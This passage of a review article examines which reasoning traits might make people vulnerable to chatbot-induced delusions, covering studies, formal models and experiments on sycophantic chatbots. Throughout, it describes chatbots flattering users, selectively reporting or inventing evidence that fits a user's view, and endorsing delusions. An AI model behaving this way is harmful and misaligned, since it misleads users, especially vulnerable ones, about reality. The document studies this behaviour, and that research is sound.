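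Regular contact with a chatbot may make it seem more alive. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated a chatbot as somewhat more alive after several days of friendly chat than after several days of keeping a journal (d = 0.33, a small effect), but not as significantly more human-like. None of this work shows that delusion-prone people see chatbots as more alive or human-like than others do, which would have to be true for this to be a marker.

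Believing that a chatbot is conscious is not in itself a delusion. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that the belief may come close to a non-bizarre delusion when a person holds it rigidly against clear counterevidence and it begins to interfere with their life. A non-bizarre delusion is one about something that could conceivably be true.

Some patients have believed that someone else was behind the chatbot's replies. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who felt neglected by her husband and talked to a chatbot about it for hours, often late at night. Its replies seemed uncannily like what she wished he would say, and she concluded that he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she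 typed them. A sycophantic chatbot is likely to give replies that match a user's wishes, and a person who looks for intentions will want to know who is behind them. But she was also badly short of sleep, and nobody had measured how readily she saw intentions before she fell ill.

People who show one marker may not show the others. Díaz-Cutraro, López-Carrilero and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between jumping to conclusions and social cognition in first-episode psychosis*, tested 121 patients and found that those who jumped to conclusions were worse at recognising emotions in others but no worse at working out what other people meant.

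### Low analytic thinking

Analytic thinking here means a willingness to check an answer that comes easily to mind. The standard measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which originally had three questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

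People who do badly on such tests accept more false claims of many kinds. According to *Limited not lazy*, correlational studies overwhelmingly agree that people with an intuitive style hold more implausible beliefs. Thinking style is less strongly linked to delusion-proneness itself. In *Do Similar Cognitive Mechanisms Encourage Delusion-Like Ideation and Belief in Fake News?*, Bronstein, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) tested how well 503 people could tell real news from fake and measured individual differences. Their full 2019 article, based on two online studies, reported that delusion-prone people believed more fake headlines than other people did, but not more true ones, and that a less analytic style may partly explain this.

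However, *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?* found a negative correlation between CRT scores and psychotic-like experiences in only one of three experiments, and its patients reasoned no less reflectively than healthy people. In all three experiments, psychotic-like experiences correlated, though not strongly, with a readiness to find meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense, which chatbots can produce in large amounts.

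In *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, participants read fake personality profiles that supposedly came from either psychology or astrology. Less analytic people found the profiles more accurate than more analytic people did, whichever source they supposedly came from. A chatbot does something similar when it tells a user what makes them special, and a less analytic user may not ask how it could know.

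However, analytic thinking may protect people less well from a chatbot than from fake news. *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* describes research suggesting that analytic people judge headlines partly by how outrageous they are. A chatbot that reaches a strange conclusion through many reasonable-sounding replies doesn't give them that warning sign. According to Treuer and Incze, the software developer who thought her husband was writing to her was highly intelligent and fond of structured, logical problems. They suspect that these traits made her delusion more systematic.

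### Overconfidence in wrong answers

Overconfidence is being surer of an answer than its accuracy warrants. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their confidence after each answer. The clearest result comes from *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence* (Rossi-Goldthorpe, Leong and colleagues, 2021), an online study of 663 people. Participants viewed pictures that each blended a face with a scene, then said which of the two was stronger and how sure they were. They then judged the same pictures again, this time after seeing a partner's bet on each answer. The partner was either a collaborator or a competitor. Exactly half the bets were right, so they gave no information about the answer.

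Many participants changed their answers anyway, towards a collaborator's bet or away from a competitor's. Paranoid participants did this more often, but paranoia explained only about 2 percent of the variation in how often people changed their answers. Paranoid participants were also much more confident in their changed answers, and paranoia explained about 12 percent of the variation in that confidence. After adjusting for participants' initial confidence, paranoia still explained about 9 percent of the variation in a score that combined the number of changes with confidence in them.

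Careless participants could produce part of this pattern, as they could in the studies of JTC. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues think this unlikely because people changed their answers mostly on the most ambiguous pictures. But the paranoid group also changed more answers on slightly clearer pictures, as careless participants would. There is less evidence from patients, but the same paper cites an experiment in which people with schizophrenia were overconfident in the advice they gave others, especially if they had delusions.

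An overconfident user would send the chatbot firmer messages from the start of the feedback loop, and would have less reason to ask whether there is another explanation.

### Expecting the world to be volatile

In a volatile world, the rules keep changing, so what you learned last month may no longer apply. Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* that paranoid people expect too much volatility, even where no other people are involved.

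They tested this with three decks of cards. In the easier setting, the best deck won 90 percent of the time, the second 50 percent and the worst 10 percent. Participants knew that the best deck might change, but not when. The best deck changed once they had chosen it on nine turns out of ten. In some versions, the odds also shifted halfway through without warning, for example to 80, 40 and 20 percent, which made it harder to tell a real change from bad luck.

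A simplified calculation shows why expectations matter. Suppose you are playing the best deck and it loses. Either you were unlucky, or the best and worst decks have just swapped. If h is the chance you give to a swap on any turn, then

probability of a swap, given a loss = 0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h))

After a single loss, someone who expects the decks to swap on 2 percent of turns should think it 16 percent likely that they have swapped. Someone who expects a swap on 20 percent of turns should think it 69 percent likely, so that one loss outweighs everything they had learned about the deck.

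Paranoid participants were no quicker than others to abandon a deck after a loss, although by this reasoning they should have been. They were more likely to abandon a deck that had just won. In the online version that went from easy to hard, they did so after 13 percent of wins in the first half, compared with 4 percent for other participants. Reed and colleagues explain this with a model in which people who expect volatility also choose more erratically.

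The link between paranoia and switching is better supported than the model's explanation for it. Across all 307 online participants, paranoia was associated with leaving a winning deck, but estimated volatility beliefs differed clearly in only one of the four task versions, which included just 16 paranoid people. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* (2024) also linked paranoia to erratic switching, with paranoia explaining about 3 percent of the variation, but found no difference between people at high clinical risk of psychosis and the comparison groups. *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating* (2026) reports that excessive switching also occurs in obsessive-compulsive disorder, apparently for different reasons.

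*Relationships between cognitive biases, decision-making, and delusions* (2023) compared several markers in the same patients and healthy people. Switching after a win was the only cognitive measure on which the two groups differed. Beliefs about volatility and poor use of evidence best explained paranoia, while a self-reported tendency to jump to conclusions best explained delusions on other themes. Users who think they have made a great discovery may therefore need different tests from users who think their colleagues are plotting.

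Beliefs about volatility may be more of a state than a trait. In *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis*, the gap in these beliefs between more and less paranoid people disappeared during the first COVID-19 lockdown and came back when society reopened. AlphaGalileo's *Research Points to New Therapies to Lessen the Severity of Delusions* (2026) reports that patients recovering from acute psychosis came to expect less volatility as their delusions eased. So a single measurement could miss someone who becomes vulnerable later.

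A chatbot user with this habit would risk giving too much weight to the latest information. If the employee believes that people's loyalties can change overnight, two years of friendly lunches will count for little against one missed email, and the chatbot's latest reply will count for a lot. The same habit should make her quick to drop the chatbot's theory when she learns something new, so it better explains how a suspicion starts than why it lasts.

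### Would a paranoid person trust a chatbot?

Paranoid people are wary of others, so they might take less advice, including from a chatbot. Some research suggests this. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* (2020) had people play a game in which a partner decides how to divide money, and found that more paranoid players learned less about their partners. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, with 693 participants, found that paranoid people stayed uncertain about their partners and held rigidly to the idea that those partners meant harm.

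Yet the paranoid participants in the picture experiment were more influenced by useless bets, and paranoia made no special difference when the partner was a competitor. Perhaps paranoid people have trouble judging when advice is good, rather than refusing advice in general. *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* (2024) supports this reading. When an adviser's intentions kept changing, 18 patients with a first episode of psychosis and 19 people at high risk adjusted less well than 19 healthy people. The groups were tiny, but the situation is relevant because a chatbot's accuracy can also change within an hour, for example when the topic moves from a recipe to a conspiracy theory.

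Distrust of people might not carry over to chatbots, which have nothing to gain from excluding anyone. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that studies disagree about whether people in the general population trust algorithms more or less than human advisers. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from a *New York Times* ethics columnist. The 187 participants found the two about equally useful, and 57 percent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

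Mistrust does not seem to protect people from false information, either. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* (2024) measured mistrust and credulity separately and found that credulous people were worse at telling fake news from real news, while mistrust made no significant difference.

Agreement may also be comforting. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* (2023) found that paranoid people were less distressed if they thought others in their social circle shared their conspiracy beliefs. A chatbot that agrees could give an isolated person the same relief and a reason to keep using it.

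Paranoia could plausibly make a user either harder or easier for a chatbot to influence. To find out which, researchers would have to give identical advice to people with high and low paranoia, telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from a chatbot, which none of these studies did.

### How the markers compare

The table includes JTC and BADE for comparison. The last column shows whether anyone has measured each marker in chatbot users and related it to delusion-like beliefs.

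| Marker | Usual measure | Evidence in patients | Evidence in the general public | Tested with chatbot users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberrant salience | Aberrant Salience Inventory; speech-illusion task | Moderate: scores differ in a meta-analysis of eight articles | Very large effect on questionnaires; mostly none on the task | Only indirectly, through survey answers about "secret messages" |
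| Over-attribution of intention | Ambiguous social situations; detecting living agents | Moderate for paranoia when pooled with milder cases; poor for patients alone | Small to medium link with severity of paranoia, in pooled samples | Case reports only |
| Low analytic thinking | Cognitive Reflection Test | Weak: no difference in one small comparison | Mixed for delusion-proneness; stronger for belief in fake news | None known |
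| Overconfidence | Confidence ratings after each answer | Limited: few studies | Medium effect in one large online study | None known |
| Volatility beliefs | Card decks whose odds change | Limited but promising: falls as delusions ease | Small effect, repeated in several samples | None known |
| Jumping to conclusions (JTC) | Beads task | Moderate: medium difference from healthy people | Little or none | None known |
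| Bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) | Short stories with changing evidence | Small to medium-large effects, from few studies of poor quality | Small effect, poor-quality evidence | Proposed as a risk, no known test |

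## Would a perfectly rational user be safe?

Chandra and colleagues (2026), a team at MIT and the University of Washington, found in simulation that a sycophantic chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user almost certain of something false. Their simulated user never decides too early or plays down contrary evidence. The simulation tested an assumption behind the search for markers, that people who pick up false beliefs from chatbots reason differently from people who don't. The team concludes that nobody should blame these spirals into false belief on irrational or careless users, according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*.

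If the model is right, a chatbot can mislead someone who has no special trait. Traits could still make a difference, and the model includes two kinds of user who fare very differently.

### How the model works

The conversation concerns a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Suppose that they are. The user starts out undecided, and every round then has four steps:

1. The user voices a view, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe says so 70 percent of the time.
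2. The chatbot collects several pieces of evidence, which tend to favour the truth but don't always.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. The sycophancy rate is the probability that it picks whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

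In the basic version, a sycophantic chatbot can also make evidence up.

The user's arithmetic is perfect. Their only mistake is in the fourth step, where they assume that the chatbot picked the evidence at random. Ten favourable reports are a good reason to become more confident if the source is impartial, but they may be almost worthless as evidence if the source selected them to please the user.

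This is enough to start a feedback loop. If an early report happens to suggest that vaccines are dangerous, the user becomes more likely to say so in the next round, and a sycophantic reply will then support that view.

### How often the simulated users went wrong

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became more than 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Even at a sycophancy rate of 10 percent, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. It became more common as sycophancy increased, and at 100 percent, half of the users became this sure of the falsehood.

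The figure is one half because a chatbot that always flatters, and can invent its evidence, gives replies that depend only on what the user says, not on the truth. An undecided user is equally likely to favor either side in their first statement, and the chatbot supports whichever side that is. The simulated users are all identical, so only luck determines which of them end up right.

They then tried two remedies, restricting the chatbot to true evidence and making the user suspicious of flattery. This "informed" user starts with no idea how sycophantic the chatbot is and works it out from how closely the replies follow the user's own views.

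| Chatbot | User | How often users became confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | Assumes it is impartial | More often than with an impartial chatbot from 10% sycophancy; half of users at 100% |
| Reports only true evidence | Assumes it is impartial | Also more often from 10%, but the rate rises more slowly |
| Can invent evidence | Suspects flattery | Much less often overall; still raised from 10% to 50%, then declines from 60% |
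| Reports only true evidence | Suspects flattery | Less often than for unsuspecting users; raised from 20% upwards |

True evidence can mislead because the chatbot chooses which truths to report. Suspicion works best against extreme flattery, which is easy to spot, and less well against a chatbot that flatters only some of the time. The informed user was also fooled more often by selected truths than by inventions, probably because selection is harder to detect.

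A rational user who is also right about what kind of source they are dealing with is nearly safe. According to probability theory, if such a user starts undecided, they will become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99. The informed user initially assumes that every level of sycophancy is equally likely, so for them this limit applies to the average across all levels. The figure of one half applies to a user who reasons perfectly from a false premise. The two users therefore differ more than a summary such as "even rational people spiral" suggests.

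Even a small risk to each user may be too high when there are so many users. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1 percent of a billion users is still a million people.

### A worked example, with and without a biased user

In a smaller version of the model, we can add a trait and see what changes. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each piece of evidence favours the truth with probability 0.6. The user believes the falsehood and keeps saying so. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence and reports one that supports the user's belief, if there is one.

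An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the falsehood 40 percent of the time. The sycophantic one fails to find any only if both pieces favour the truth, so

chance of reporting support for the falsehood = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

We can track the user's belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds on the falsehood. Zero means undecided, and 4.6 means 99 percent sure. Each report moves the log-odds up or down by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The average change per round is then

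impartial chatbot: 0.40 × 0.405 − 0.60 × 0.405 = −0.08

sycophantic chatbot: 0.64 × 0.405 − 0.36 × 0.405 = +0.11

The user drifts towards the truth with the impartial chatbot, but with the sycophantic one, an undecided user who leans towards the falsehood would be 99 percent sure of it after about 40 rounds, even though every report was true.

If the user gives evidence against their belief half its proper weight, a simple version of the bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE), the drift becomes +0.04 with the impartial chatbot and +0.19 with the sycophantic one. The table also includes a third user, who gives every report one and a half times its proper weight, as a hasty reasoner might.

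| User | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot | Added by sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs evidence correctly | −0.08 | +0.11 | 0.19 |
| Counts contrary evidence at half weight | +0.04 | +0.19 | 0.15 |
| Counts all evidence at one and a half times its weight | −0.12 | +0.17 | 0.29 |

The biased user ends up worse off than the careful one with either chatbot, and with the sycophantic chatbot reaches 99 percent certainty of the falsehood in about 25 rounds instead of 40. But sycophancy adds less to the biased user's drift than to the careful user's (0.15 against 0.19), because it replaces contrary evidence with supporting evidence, and the biased user was already ignoring half of the contrary evidence. A marker can therefore predict who holds false beliefs without identifying the people sycophancy affects most.

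The hasty user shows the opposite pattern. They find the truth faster than anyone else in the table when the chatbot is impartial, but a sycophantic chatbot misleads them faster than it misleads the careful user. Sycophancy also makes more difference to them than to either of the other users. They might have no unusual beliefs before using a sycophantic chatbot, so a questionnaire about odd beliefs could miss them.

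Whether a trait counts as a moderator also depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. A person who talks to no chatbot and hears nothing about the subject has a drift of zero. The sycophantic chatbot adds 0.11 to that for the careful user and 0.19 for the biased one, so the bias appears to make people more susceptible, but it appears to make them less susceptible when the comparison is an impartial chatbot. Two sound experiments can therefore give different results if one compares the sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one and the other compares it with no chatbot.

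### A test with real people

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a person sees some initial evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the chatbot about it. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples of what the world would look like if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw its examples from the world as it is.

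The person treats these examples as independent evidence, although the chatbot chose them to fit the hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such people, the reply doesn't change how popular each hypothesis is, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Each person still grows more confident in their own guess, because the examples they receive keep fitting it. As in Chandra and colleagues' model, this doesn't require anyone to be prone to confirmation bias.

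They tested this on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule here was simply that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the participant saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences. Each participant had one of five versions:

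| Version of the chatbot | What it did | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Showed sequences that fit the rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Showed sequences that fit both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
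| Default | Ran the game with no instructions about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, yet their confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and last rounds. Confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who used the confirming version, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 with random sequences. Among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot became 10.5 points more confident.

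The effect on confidence is more convincing than some of the comparisons of discovery rates. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming versions (8.4 versus 14.1 percent) could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group. But dropouts are unlikely to explain the fivefold difference in discovery rates between those two groups. If another 16 percent of the random group had stayed and failed, about 25 percent would still have found the rule.

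The default chatbot kept showing people sequences that fit their guesses, without ever having to say anything false. This is the mechanism in both models. Praise seems to have mattered less than this choice of examples, since the agreeable version did no worse than the default.

A rise of 5 points in about five minutes, on a puzzle people have no stake in, is much less than a delusion. Batista and Griffiths say it remains to be seen whether the same happens with deeply held beliefs. They also compared versions of a chatbot, not people with different habits of thought. About 6 percent of people with the default chatbot found the rule, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they reasoned differently or made lucky guesses.

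### Do real users resemble the simulated ones?

A sycophantic chatbot can even move people away from their first inclination in ordinary decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it, so about 62 in every 100 arguments were supportive. That is close to the worked example, where 64 in every 100 reports support the user.

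After talking to the chatbot, people on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, whereas the worked example predicts that they should move further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic reduced this effect but did not push people apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

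Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The models can't capture this because they give supporting and opposing arguments the same weight. A person leaning one way has probably already thought of the arguments on that side, so the new information comes from the few opposing ones. This may not hold for someone who thinks they have found a hidden message, because the chatbot is inventing most of the arguments on both sides. The decisions were also brief and separate, so a feedback loop had little chance to build up.

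The user who goes wrong half the time takes every reply at face value. Real users also seem bad at discounting flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an ordinary chatbot and two sycophantic ones similarly on trust, respect and satisfaction. They trusted a chatbot designed to be objective less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 on average).

Telling real people about sycophancy may help them less than it helps the simulated user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) asked participants to rate, among other things, whether their own behaviour in a situation had been right and whether they should apologise. As its title indicates, the labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The Decoder describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who recognised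 that his chatbot was flattering him and still came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. The informed user in the model also calculates how much evidence each reply provides after accounting for flattery, which is harder than recognising flattery.

The simulated user never forgets a report, so small influences can add up without limit. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated how long a chatbot's influence lasts from 390,447 messages donated by 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. When a chatbot message endorsed a delusion, the user became more likely to endorse one too. But this effect fell by half within one further user message, and only about 8 percent of it remained after three.

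Even if a chatbot endorsed the delusion in every reply, influence that fades this quickly would build up to only about 1.7 times that of a single reply. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages kept the delusions going for longer, and Mehta and colleagues found it to be the strongest influence in the logs. The models leave this out because their chatbots respond only to the user's latest view. However, the logs record what people wrote, and a person can keep believing something without repeating it.

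The simulated users learn about the world only through the chatbot, while most people also have friends, colleagues and search engines. In the worked example, an impartial piece of evidence from elsewhere moves the careful user by −0.08 on average, so two per round would more than cancel the sycophantic chatbot's +0.11.

They would not help the user who counts contrary evidence at half weight. For that person, even impartial evidence adds 0.04 to the drift, so hearing more of it makes things worse. It would help only if each piece favoured the truth more than two thirds of the time, instead of 60 percent. Two people with the same chatbot and the same friends could therefore differ in whether they recover.

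### Anyone can be misled, but not equally easily

Chandra and colleagues prove that a user without reasoning faults can spiral into false beliefs. This refutes the claim that only people with some special trait are at risk. It doesn't show whether some people are at greater risk than others, because a simulation in which all users are the same cannot measure differences between them. The Decoder describes the model as a theoretical upper limit on how robust people can be, which means that real users should do worse, some perhaps much worse than others.

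Perfect rationality probably doesn't set an upper limit on how safe a user can be. A person who gets bored after ten rounds, or never takes a chatbot's word for anything, will do better than a perfect reasoner who trusts it. In Chandra and colleagues' comparison, the suspicious user went wrong much less often than the trusting one, which suggests that trust matters a great deal. Users differ in how readily they trust a chatbot, but this trait is not one of the reasoning biases that psychologists have linked to delusions.

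Other equally formal models give traits a central role. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user with three quantities: how readily they slip into a delusional view, how readily they come out of one, and how much they love flattery. If the first two are equal, the model reduces to

rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

Here H is the log-odds of the delusional view, and r is the rate of slipping into that view, which equals the rate of coming out of it. The feedback strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The first term pushes the user towards an extreme, and the second pulls them back towards being undecided.

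If a is below 2r, the pull always returns the user to being undecided. Above 2r, the user settles on one side or the other. With r = 0.5 and a chatbot with an echo strength of 1 (again, only as an illustration), a user whose love of flattery is 0.9 ends up undecided. A user at 1.5 ends up about 84 percent sure of one view, and a user at 2 about 90 percent sure. Near the threshold, a small difference between two people can mean that the chatbot has a lasting effect on one but not the other.

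Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their model to any data, so it is not evidence that love of flattery works this way. They also assume that an informed user is almost immune to flattery, which Chandra and colleagues' simulations and the study of warning labels both give reason to doubt. Both models include the feedback loop and differ mainly in their assumptions about users, so mathematics alone cannot show how much traits matter.

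Neither model captures everything that clinicians mean by a delusion. Nielsen and Osler argue that accounts based on reinforced beliefs leave out how sustained affirmation can change a person's sense of reality, which a probability attached to a yes-or-no fact can't represent. Unlike a delusion, a perfect reasoner's false belief also weakens with contrary evidence. In the worked example, a careful user who had become 99 percent sure of the falsehood would be undecided again after about 57 rounds with an impartial chatbot. The user who counts contrary evidence at half weight would, on average, keep growing more certain of the falsehood.

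## In experiments, do user traits change how much a chatbot sways people?

Since 2025, thousands of volunteers have taken part in randomised experiments with sycophantic chatbots. These experiments can detect moderators, which are traits that change the size of a chatbot's effect. But none appears to have measured delusion-proneness, schizotypy, jumping to conclusions (JTC) or a bias against disconfirmatory evidence (BADE) before participants talked to the chatbot.

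The biggest gap in the evidence is experimental testing of whether user traits change how much a chatbot sways people. Dohnány and colleagues tested their feedback loop only on simulated users. The other literature on AI-associated delusions that Augustin and colleagues review consists of symptom descriptions, typologies, a case report and chat log analyses.

The experiments also looked at other traits, such as personality and attitudes to AI, and mostly found no effect on how much a chatbot swayed people. But most of the experiments were too small to detect any but the strongest effects.

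### Flattery about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for moderators, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. One had announced his wife's pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong.

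In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and critical replies in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
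| Imagined conflict; reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict; reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict; eight-round live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and attitudes to AI, and took a ten-question personality test. People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the critical one, and no trait significantly changed the size of this difference. Some traits did predict how much people trusted the chatbot overall. In the live chat, for example, people with more positive attitudes to AI trusted the chatbot more, whichever version they used.

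The answer is less clear for people's judgments of the conflict. In the first experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who felt more positive about AI. Each extra point on the attitude scale added about 0.3 points to flattery's effect on how right they felt. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that this difference was no longer statistically significant in the live chat.

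The preprint also reports that flattery reduced willingness to repair the relationship more among people who felt more positive about AI. For each additional attitude point, the reduction was 0.21 points larger with imagined conflicts and 0.20 points larger with real ones. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction for testing about twenty possible moderators. The finding may still deserve more attention because two separate samples gave nearly the same estimate, which would be a fairly large coincidence if attitudes made no difference.

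However, participants reported their attitudes to AI after the conversation, so an agreeable chatbot could have improved the attitudes that supposedly made people receptive to it. The other moderator in the published paper, how objective people thought their adviser was, has the same problem. Flattery had more influence on people who saw the adviser as more objective (an extra 0.72 points on feeling right). But they were judging a reply they had just read, so their ratings are weak evidence of who would have been susceptible beforehand.

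Trust may also matter less than these results suggest. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgments just as much.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible", not only people who are already vulnerable. Their results show that flattery affects ordinary volunteers, but not that it affects everyone equally. An average rise of one point could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that a quarter of people moved by four and the rest did not move, and ten personality questions would not necessarily identify that quarter.

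Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of the user. They had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. A trait that made people sensitive to criticism would therefore look like a trait that made them sensitive to flattery.

### Political opinions

An experiment with a neutral comparison can separate the two. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people talk to chatbots across three experiments. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used a version that validated their views, another used one that questioned them, and a third used the ordinary chatbot. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are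 "better than average"*. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so. People who talked to validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased.

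In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated factual arguments from validation. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that how someone weighs one-sided evidence may affect how much each conversation changes their attitudes, and that people who like validation may come back more often. However, the abstract reports only average effects and mentions no traits that changed them.

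*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, from November 2026, found much weaker effects on opinions. It randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or ordinary. The participants discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In automated tests where a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

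Yet people changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, 3.6 percent with the ordinary version and 9.7 percent with the strongly sycophantic version. If flattery reassures people, we would expect confidence to fall less often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, though the numbers are small.

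One explanation is that the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views more than 70 percent of the time in the tests. Another is that people exchanged only three or four messages per topic. Participants reported how often they used chatbots and how familiar they were with each topic, but the paper reports no tests of whether either trait changed the chatbot's influence. With about 50 people per version, such tests would have been nearly worthless.

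### Talking people out of beliefs

BADE predicts that some people will barely respond when a chatbot argues against their beliefs. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs come closer to testing this than the studies of flattery, because the chatbot supplies contrary evidence. They build on a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which tailored conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

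In a follow-up study, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed. Those without one described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds. Among the 955 people in the final sample, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other dubious beliefs fell by 5. The drops did not differ significantly between the half of participants who thought they were talking to an AI and the half who thought they were talking to an expert.

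The people who held conspiracy theories therefore changed their minds more than the others, despite their reputation for stubbornness. The difference may come from the beliefs rather than the people, since a specific claim about a plot may be easier to rebut than a vague one about health. The article does not report whether conspiracy-mindedness, analytic thinking or trust in AI changed the effect.

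Part of the fall may also have nothing to do with the chatbot. Boissin and colleagues kept only people who were initially at least 50 percent confident in their belief, and all of them heard arguments against it. People selected for a high first answer tend to give a somewhat lower second one even if nothing happens in between. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* addressed this problem by including a control group. According to its full title, the beliefs fell "not because of but despite" the chatbot "being perceived as AI".

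Sycophancy can do harm just by leaving out such corrections. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studied novices solving problems with a chatbot, found that more of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct when the chatbot was less sycophantic. A person with BADE would presumably benefit less from the less sycophantic version, as in the worked example in the previous section.

### Why finding no moderator means little

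Moderators are much harder to detect than average effects. For an experiment with two equal groups, the number of people needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

people needed = 31.4 × (spread / effect)²

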